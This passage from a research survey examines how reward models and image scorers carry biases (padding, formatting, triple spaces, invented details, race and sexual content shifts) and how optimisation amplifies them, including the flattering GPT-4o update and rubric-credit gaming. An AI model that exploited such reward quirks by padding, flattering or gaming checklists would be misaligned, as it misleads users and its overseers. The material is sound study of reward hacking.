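Just before it calculates a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, *h*. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, that roughly stands for padding. They then removed that direction from every answer before the reward model scored it:

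$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

After the correction, DeBERTa favoured padded answers less strongly, and the newer models penalised them less strongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The researchers also tried the length correction with best-of-*n* sampling, using 64 candidates per request. On general requests, the average size of the correlation between length and score among candidates fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths questions, the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. This is better evidence than a benchmark of fixed pairs because it shows what happens when the scorer selects answers.

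The same method reduced the penalty for uncertainty in all five models and the effect of position in three. It did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favour correct suggestions. The researchers also don't expect a single direction to capture model style, which is mixed up with an answer's content. Padding is easier to remove because the reward model represents it more separately from correctness.

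### Searching for preferences nobody has listed

The audits so far could only test features that someone had thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) gave a language model sample answers with their scores and asked what the high-scoring ones had in common, without telling it that they were looking for biases. Their program tested each suggested feature on minimal pairs, kept the features that the reward model scored higher but a judge model rated lower, and asked for variations on them.

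A search program run on a leading Skywork reward model found that the model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The program found this by accident, after a typo in one sample answer led it to test misspellings, then repeated words, then extra spaces. Invented details in answers about events that never happened also raised the score, by 2.52 points on average, though the judge preferred the answers with them only 15.6% of the time. No people voted on the pairs, but few users are likely to ask for triple spaces.

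Wang and colleagues also found that reward models' preferences depend on the kind of request. Formatting an answer as a list changed its score by an average of 0.02 points across a broad mix of requests, but added 2.30 points for requests for how-to guides. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.30-point gap corresponds to a predicted 91% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, while a 0.02-point gap is nearly an even split. The preference for lists in how-to guides may be reasonable, but an audit that averaged over all requests would miss it.

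In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. To test an explanation, a second language model adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers then used DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed. For one reward model, 48% of the best version's explanations passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

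An explanation of a reward model's preference can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In one example, a user asks why waves are always on land. Adding a question to the worse answer about which kind of wave the user meant raised its score by about 2.5 points, but the edit also deleted an odd question about waves on the moon. Removing a similar request for clarification from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

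From 100 pairs, the method identified 15 recurring preferences in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. These included preferences for direct answers with little embellishment, but also for broader background, closing summaries and elaboration that adds little information. These seemingly contradictory preferences may apply to different requests. For example, the model could reward a bare date for a question about the Eiffel Tower and a long introduction for a question about French history.

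He and colleagues also looked for harmful shortcuts, using cases where RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with people's votes. They found six:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- using more polished or technical language
- repeating details from the user's request
- mentioning related topics that the user didn't ask about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

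The first, third and fourth are clear examples of unrequested content. But the search was partly guided. The instructions for writing the first training explanations named unnecessary length, formatting, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and the training data included pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Finding padding again is therefore weaker evidence than finding triple spaces.

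*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched preference data instead of a reward model. A language model read unlabelled examples and wrote small programs to detect patterns, such as whether an answer exceeds a certain length. The researchers kept a pattern only if it predicted the labels in one part of the data and in another. On RewardBench 2, this method found patterns of length, formatting and apologetic refusals that nobody had specified beforehand. In the benchmark's section on whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting mostly marked the rejected answers. In the section on precise instruction-following, the researchers kept none of the 95 candidate patterns.

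They didn't test whether any reward model uses these patterns, and their experiments on text classifiers show that a model may not use a pattern even when it is strong in the data. The odds of a particular label were about ten times higher when one combination of words was present, but neither of the two classifiers relied on that combination. Minimal pairs are therefore still needed to test whether a reward model uses a pattern found in preference data.

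### A policy may never exploit what an audit finds

An audit measures what a reward model would reward if a policy produced it. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether policies learn the preferences they found, and Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a model trained against it. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because its starting model is so unlikely to produce the text that would be rewarded.

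Under the reweighting formula, how often a feature appears after optimisation depends heavily on how often the base model already uses it. In one batch of tests, triple spaces added 0.41 points to the score, while across a broad mix of requests bold text added 0.39. Assume that each answer with the feature gains exactly that much, β is 0.1, and nothing else affects the score. If the base model uses triple spaces in one answer in a billion, the ideal policy uses them in about 60 in a billion. If it uses bold text in 30% of answers, the ideal policy uses it in about 96%, so users are far more likely to notice the bold text.

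## What does optimisation add to images?

Several groups of researchers have audited image scorers and also used optimisation to raise the score, comparing the pictures before and after. Their results cover four kinds of change. If someone requests a photo of a doctor holding a mug, optimisation might put flowers on the desk (an added object), make the doctor look younger (a changed attribute), give the photo the same glossy light as every other picture (a uniform style) or draw a sixth finger (an artefact). The evidence is strong for changed attributes and a uniform style, mixed for artefacts and weak for added objects.

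### The common image scorers

Many image scorers start from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) made one called PickScore by training CLIP further on about 584,000 choices. The choices came from a web app where people typed a request, received two pictures and chose the one they preferred. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people who hadn't written the requests and 56.8% for random guessing. The researchers noticed that PickScore often favoured prettier pictures than CLIP did, and that these sometimes followed the request less closely.

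The scorer in *ImageReward* (2023) was trained on 136,892 pairs of pictures for 8,878 requests. Annotators rated each picture for its match to the request, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking the pictures. The Human Preference Score (HPS) was trained on people's rankings of pictures from ten generators. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues note in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) that the HPS annotators considered both image quality and the match to the request, but that quality took precedence.

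PickScore, ImageReward and HPS score a picture together with its request, but the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores the picture alone, so a plain mug gets the same score whatever the user asked for. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that about 60% of the predictor's training pictures came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the rest were AI-generated, and 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for those. They also ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or more out of 10. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high.

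Developers also used this predictor to choose training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. A scorer can therefore influence what a base model draws even before reward optimisation.

### Sexual content and bare skin

Abdel Magid and colleagues used a program called ReNO to optimise the starting noise for each request over 100 rounds. They used three generators that produce a picture in a single step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

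The requests followed a template, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday activities, and some left out the group or the activity. None asked for sexual content.

A classifier sorted each picture into one of four levels of sexual content, and the researchers counted every picture above "neutral". A second program measured how much of the visible person, including hair and clothes, was bare skin on the body.

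PickScore increased both sexual content and bare skin more than any other scorer. It raised the rate of sexual content by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects, and the increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women. The largest rise in sexual content for any pairing of scorer and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α.

The researchers also optimised pictures for a control score that depends only on the amount of fine detail. The score uses no training data, so it can't contain a preference learned from votes. The main text and the supplement differ on whether it rewards more detail or less.

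No users took part in this study, but someone who asks for a photo of a woman eating a pizza is unlikely to want her shown undressed, so this is one of the clearer cases of an unwelcome change.

### Race and gender

A request for "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's race or gender, and the generator has to choose both. No single choice is wrong, so a bias shows up only across many pictures.

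To measure it, Abdel Magid and colleagues needed starting pictures of people from different groups for the same neutral request. Generators rarely produce such variety, so they searched for noise that would give, for example, a Black female doctor when the request was only "doctor". They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, though the search sometimes failed. They then optimised the noise for each scorer and classified the person in the picture before and after.

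After optimisation for HPS, the classifier labelled the person White in 89.2% of the pictures that began with a non-White person. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. For Black subjects, it was more than 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. People labelled White at the start nearly always kept that label. Optimising for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women into men.

When the researchers ran the test in reverse, lowering the scores instead of raising them, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White. This makes it less likely that the unusual starting noise was so fragile that any change would have returned the picture to the generator's usual doctor.

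### How the scorers rate matched pictures

The second half of the study tested whether the scorers themselves favour some groups. Abdel Magid and colleagues took three existing collections of matched pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. They scored them with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether the picture shows what the request describes. For each request, they fitted the equation

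$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})$$

where *s* is the score. If a scorer ignored race and gender, the last three coefficients would be close to zero.

On average, 27.4 of a scorer's 30 largest gender gaps came from requests that named an occupation. Scorers tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation in the United States. Men still scored higher in many occupations with a female majority, but women did not score higher in occupations with a male majority. The gaps were smaller in pictures that also showed uniforms and workplaces.

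HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest on average, even when the request described a "dishonest" person. Noise optimisation with the same two scorers had also turned the most people White. Together, these results are evidence both that the scorers favour a feature and that optimising for their scores makes it more common. However, some of the matched pictures differed in earrings, facial hair or background as well as race.

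Another important limit of the study is that automatic classifiers made all the judgements about sexual content, race and gender. A further limit is that the race classifier and HPS both rely on CLIP. The classifier used CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race, so raising the HPS score might change the classifier's output more than a person would notice. ImageReward builds on a different model and gave similar results, so this overlap is less likely to explain the whole effect.

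The other limit is that the researchers optimised one picture at a time. Their results don't show whether a generator trained with one of these scorers would keep drawing White doctors after the scorer was switched off.

### Attractive faces, before and after fine-tuning

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) provide evidence from fine-tuning and trace one preference from human votes to the trained generator.

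Researchers asked 47 people to rank faces and told them that all the pictures were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did so even when asked to judge image quality, though the tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

The same preference appeared in scorers. A program edited 100 photographs of faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore (0.64), two versions of HPS (0.68 and 0.52) and a scorer called MPS (0.49). Its correlation with ImageReward's scores was only 0.30, possibly because ImageReward's annotators were encouraged less to follow their personal taste.

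The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPS, and a face generator against PickScore. After each of three passes through the training data, they generated 5,000 pictures and had another model estimate how attractive the faces were. Estimated attractiveness tended to rise in both runs, and the faces became younger and more female. They compared each generator with its own starting point, not with a run that used a neutral reward, but the results show that changed attributes can become part of the generator itself.

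Noise optimisation had the same effect, even when the prompt described the opposite. Mannering and colleagues requested "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the HPS score. On a scale from 0 to 1, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo.

The direction of a change can depend on the scorer. Fine-tuning against HPS and PickScore made faces more female, while noise optimisation with ImageReward turned many women into men.

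### Convergence on one look

An image generator can produce good pictures that all look alike. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the image generator FLUX.1 Dev against HPS with two versions of GRPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, for 300 steps each.

Their benchmark contains 3,200 requests, most of which explicitly ask for variety, such as faces of different ages, paintings in 27 styles, or pictures with dim light or neon colours. It has four measures:

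- **Faces:** the average similarity between all pairs of faces.
- **Art styles:** how much of a large collection of real paintings the generated pictures resemble, relative to a sample of other real paintings.
- **Layout:** how much the positions of objects differ between pictures for the same request.
- **Tone:** the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast, added together.

The table also includes D²-Align, the researchers' own training method.

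| Measure | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower means more variety) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Range of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Variety of tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |
| HPS score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |

Both versions of GRPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, raised the HPS score and reduced variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of the base model's range of art styles. Twenty human evaluators also compared five models and chose the one that best produced the requested variety. For tone, they picked the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

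D²-Align tries to correct the score before training the generator. Chen and colleagues had noticed that HPS overrates glossy pictures, but gives them lower scores if the word "realistic" is added to the request. Instead of choosing words by hand, they learned a list of numbers, *b*, that shifts HPS's representation of the request, *e*. They calculated

$$\tilde{e} = e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

where *e*₊ and *e*₋ are *e* + *b* and *e* − *b*, each scaled to length 1. They then trained the generator on scores that used ẽ in place of *e*.

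This kept or increased variety on every measure, but the generator was trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for each GRPO run. A fairer test added the correction to DanceGRPO without changing its other settings. The range of art styles rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the variety of tone from 0.259 to 0.437. The ordinary HPS score reached only 0.319, barely above the base model's, so much of the benefit may come from optimising that score less strongly.

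Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether image generators follow requests for features that people often dislike, such as blur, poor lighting, clashing colours or sadness. They rewrote 300 picture captions to request such features. Each generator drew one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption, and a judge model decided which picture fitted the rewritten caption better. For a FLUX model trained with DanceGRPO on HPS and CLIP scores, the judge preferred the picture made from the rewritten caption only about 36% of the time.

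The same model also had trouble showing negative emotions. When asked for anger, it produced faces that scored 0.27 for anger on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1 Dev. For happiness, it scored 0.61 and FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.50.

Failure to understand the requests doesn't explain the scorers' part in this. Guo and colleagues gave several scorers the rewritten captions and both pictures. CLIP agreed with the judge model 91.3% of the time, but the latest version of HPS agreed only 38.1% of the time, often scoring the conventional picture higher even though the caption asked for something else.

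These requests were deliberately unusual, so they don't show how often ordinary users meet the problem. Not every kind of preference training causes it. FLUX Krea, which its developers trained on their own taste, followed these requests better than FLUX.1 Dev, though it also started from a different base model.

### Artefacts, and why combining rewards helps only partly

Chen and colleagues also trained FLUX.1 Dev on the sum of the HPS and CLIP scores. Adding the CLIP score reduced the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. With Flow-GRPO, the range of art styles was 0.133, compared with 0.044 for HPS alone and 0.179 for the base model.

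Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, examined why combining rewards has limited success. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that handles both text and images, with four rewards:

- HPS
- Grounding DINO, a program that detects whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the request
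- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Optimising for HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and made the images less accurate in which objects they showed and where. Optimising for Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, but scores for visual appeal fell. If the prompt asks for a mug, HPS might encourage a colourful background and Grounding DINO an almost empty one.

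All four rewards left structural artefacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures where only one had an artefact. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and the LAION predictor did so in 42%. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs, presumably because it can still recognise a bent tennis racket as a tennis racket.

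Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training more stable and gave moderate gains on both kinds of measure. But the colours stayed oversaturated because HPS still dominated training. The artefacts also remained, because combining scores can only correct a fault that at least one of them penalises, and neither scorer reliably penalises artefacts.

The researchers therefore built a separate scorer, ArtifactReward. It asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the score. A program repeatedly rewrote the question, using about 200 labelled pictures to find the most effective wording. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the pairs, though this figure is too high if any of those pictures were also used to tune the question.

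Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised GPT-4o's average realism rating for the smaller version of Janus-Pro from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the average rating for visual appeal from 0.61 to 0.55. Some of the appeal seems to have come from the exaggerated colours.

It is less clear that optimisation creates artefacts. Before this training, the smaller Janus-Pro had a realism rating of 0.36, and all four rewards raised it, to between 0.41 and 0.48. The larger version started at 0.55. HPS lowered its rating to 0.47 and Grounding DINO to 0.52, while ORM and the combined reward raised it slightly. Realism covers more than artefacts, but these results suggest the rewards often fail to remove faults the generator already had. Whether they also add new ones seems to depend on the generator and the reward.

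### Added objects

The flowers beside the mug are the simplest example of unrequested content, but these studies provide the least evidence about added objects of that kind. The closest evidence is the vivid backgrounds that Hong and colleagues noticed when they looked at the pictures, and they did not count what the pictures contained.

Chen and colleagues used the GenEval benchmark to test whether images had the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Training against HPS alone lowered the score from 0.663 to 0.522 with DanceGRPO and to 0.517 with Flow-GRPO. Extra objects may explain part of the drop, but a missing object or a wrong colour would also lower the score.

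There is better evidence that scorers might fail to penalise additions. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that widely used scorers are poor at counting objects and judging how they relate to each other. A scorer that can't reliably tell two mugs from three is unlikely to penalise an unrequested third mug. Training on preferences makes scorers worse at these tasks, even when they start from a strong vision-language model.

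As a remedy, the paper adds training pairs that show the same picture with two different requests, only one of which fits. Both options look equally attractive, so the scorer has to check the picture's content. Reinforcement learning with this scorer improved generators' GenEval results by an average of 5.5%.

A weak penalty makes it easier for unrequested additions to spread, but it isn't evidence that they do. To spread, they must also raise the reward or appear alongside something else that does, and rewards based on object detection seem to favour simpler scenes.

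## What does optimisation add to written answers?

Additions to text are easier to count than additions to pictures. A program can measure an answer's length and count its headings, bullet points and emojis before and after training. Suppose a base model answers a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened with one sentence, and the trained model gives a heading, six bullet points and a compliment on the question. Counting would show that the answer grew, but not what caused the growth or whether the reader minded.

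### Length in early preference training

Researchers noticed early on that preference training made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training method. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit came with the extra length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning older than GRPO, on three sets of preference data:

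- WebGPT, in which people compared answers to general questions
- Stack, in which upvotes on a technical forum decided which answer was better
- RLCD, in which a language model wrote both a helpful and a deliberately unhelpful reply

The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The win rates show how often simulated judges preferred the answers to the base model's.

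| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 base-model answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

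Singhal and colleagues calculated the third row by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it, so they repeated the test with a stronger penalty for diverging from the base model. The share of the gain not explained by length then rose to 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

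They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The formula gives the highest score to an answer of exactly *L* tokens, with *L* set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Answers from models trained on this formula won about as often as answers from models trained on a reward model.

A preference for long answers among the simulated judges, which were language models, can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight base-model answers was longer on average than the answers of the length-trained policy, yet it won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the base model discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more description. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on those two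 datasets fell to 53% and 51%. The experiment therefore shows that training with these reward models achieved little that a crude rule couldn't. It doesn't show that the longer answers were worse, and no people judged them.

The preference data only mildly favoured longer answers, which won 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. The policy trained on the resulting reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the simulated judges preferred it to the ordinary trained policy 57% of the time. This suggests that the reward model caused the longer answers on Stack. On RLCD, the same balancing barely changed the reward model's correlation with length.

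### Length growth since then

Models now write far more than they did in 2023. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, it grows about fivefold a year. Models changed in many other ways over the same period, so the trend can't be attributed to reward optimisation.

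Controlled training runs are more informative, and some still show large growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a benchmark of chat requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A variant that accounts for length when scaling the reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no increase in length, averaging 1,178 tokens.

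Reward optimisation can also make answers shorter. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with a reward model to training with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the base model's answers averaged 668 tokens and those of the verifier-trained models 434 to 440. For models trained with the reward model, the average depended on the training requests. It was 400 tokens after training on maths questions, 528 and 665 after training on two sets of more open-ended requests, and 729 after training on chat requests alone. Only the model trained on chat requests alone wrote longer answers than the base model.

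The same paper adjusted win rates on another chat benchmark for length and formatting. The adjustment lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended requests by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points but didn't change the ranking. Length explains some of these models' advantage here, though apparently much less than on WebGPT.

Answers also commonly grow longer when a judge model scores them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on professional questions with many judges. Average answers grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, whichever judge supplied the reward. These runs had no effective penalty for moving away from the base model. The paper cautions that its data can't separate useful elaboration from padding, which is fair, since a legal question may deserve a longer answer than a simple factual one. Optimisation can also make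 answers too short. In one run, average length fell from 808 tokens to about one.

### How little biased data it takes to spread formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting from preference data to a trained policy. They first removed every pair with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had this formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

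They tested each reward model on 200 minimal pairs. The table shows how often it chose the formatted answer.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, and 0.14% is at most about 100. The added pairs were unusually clear evidence because the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. In natural data, the unformatted answer would win in some pairs, so the same number of natural pairs would probably have less effect.

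The researchers next used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers, ranked by one of four reward models: an unbiased one, one biased towards bold text, one towards lists and one towards both. All four resulting policies used more bold text and lists than the base model, which already used plenty. The policy trained with the bold-biased reward model used more bold text than the one trained with the unbiased model, and the policy trained with the model biased towards both used more of both features. Because the runs differed only in the reward model, this is good evidence that a reward model's bias towards formatting causes a policy to use more of it.

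The growth under the unbiased reward model needs another explanation. The model's slight preference for bold text may have been enough to cause it. Lists may also have been more common among the better answers, in which case they could have spread without being rewarded themselves, as traits did in the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues.

Training that repeatedly generates and scores new answers added more formatting than a single round of training. Starting from a model that used less formatting, Zhang and colleagues compared one round of DPO on 60,000 requests with three successive rounds on 20,000 each. After its first round, the repeated version already used about as much formatting as the single-round model, and it went on to use much more. PPO also led to more formatting than the single round did. This is probably because each new round starts from more heavily formatted answers, which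 give the reward model more formatting to reward.

None of these tests measured whether readers wanted the lists. In the existing preference data that Zhang and colleagues examined, people tended to choose answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 showed the same preferences, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. A developer who replaces human voters with a judge model may therefore reward emojis that the voters would not have favoured.

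### What voters on Arena favour

Arena was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two models chosen by the site, and votes on them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the models' names stay hidden until after the vote, so reputation can't influence it. Voters can still be influenced by the style of the answers.

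*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared the model's choices with the votes. It scored agreement beyond chance from −1 to 1, giving less weight to traits on which the answers often tied. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and greater length 0.16, both above factual correctness at 0.11. Conciseness scored −0.09 and ending with a follow-up question −0.03.

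A judge model can easily identify which answer has more bullet points but may miss a factual error, so the measurements may understate the link between votes and correctness. They therefore don't show that voters care more about bullet points than about truth. Findeis and colleagues also stress that their figures are correlations. Longer answers may win because they contain more of what the voter needed.

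Voters' expertise may matter too. In another dataset, where several people judged the same answers, the figure for length was 0.30 and 0.32 for two groups of experts, and 0.37 for both groups of non-experts.

### The chat version of Llama 4 Maverick

A developer who wants to do well on Arena has a reason to train for these preferences. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1417, but attributed it to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

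The site's operators responded within days, saying Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, added the downloadable version to the site and changed their rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the previous rules had not forbidden customised entries, and Meta described this one as a chat-optimised version, one of several variants it was trying out.

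Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter article from that week, called the Arena version's character "juvenile" and the released model's tone reasonable. Findeis and colleagues mention wider complaints that the Arena version was wordy and full of emojis.

Arena can estimate how much a model's style contributes to its rank. In simplified form, it adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + \gamma (z_A - z_B)]}}$$

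Here *r* is each model's strength, *z* measures a feature of its answer, such as length, and γ is the advantage that the feature brings across all votes. The ranking uses only *r*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth with an adjustment for length and formatting. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone to the adjustment, and the model again ranked lower than it did without any adjustment. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

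Arena points out that this analysis is observational, and that cheerful answers may also be better. If so, the adjustment removes some credit for quality.

It is well documented that Meta tuned its Arena entry for conversation, that the entry had a showy style and that its rank depended partly on that style. The link between the tuning and the style is an inference, because Meta described how it trained the released model (supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning and a light round of DPO) but not what it did differently for the Arena version. Training with a reward model based on votes like Arena's could have produced the emojis, but so could chatty example answers or a standing instruction to be enthusiastic. It is also unclear whether the style was unwelcome. Many voters chose the model's answers in one-off blind comparisons, while some of the people who complained had used it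 at greater length.

### The flattering GPT-4o

Three weeks later, OpenAI had a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

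Only some of this behaviour is unrequested content in the simplest sense. An editor could delete praise for a question about the Eiffel Tower, but couldn't fix a reply that endorses a bad plan by deleting part of it, because the advice itself is at fault.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

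The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change, including the thumbs signal, "may have played a part" once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI gave no results from a training run without the thumbs signal, though such a run would be the most direct way to measure the signal's contribution.

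The problem got through OpenAI's tests before release. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response.

That response fits the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose voters chose the more flattering answer about half the time. People don't reliably reject flattery when they judge one reply. A thumbs-up also doesn't measure how often the model gives such praise, so a trial that relies mainly on these ratings will miss the same problem the reward misses.

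### Training answers against a checklist

A rubric states what a good answer needs, which might make it a safer reward than a thumbs-up. Mahmoud and colleagues tested rubric rewards on medical and science questions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results but were not used in training.

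The weak judge made the problem worse by giving credit too easily. In the medical run, the panel of three models reviewed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. All three rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Another was giving credit for mentioning the right topic without making the required point. In both cases, an answer can gain credit by mentioning many things briefly.

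For the medical run with the strong judge, where most of the credit was deserved, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria only 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Almost half of the total weight was on specific facts that an answer had to state. The absence-based criteria included checks for false statements as well as for unwanted content.

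During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

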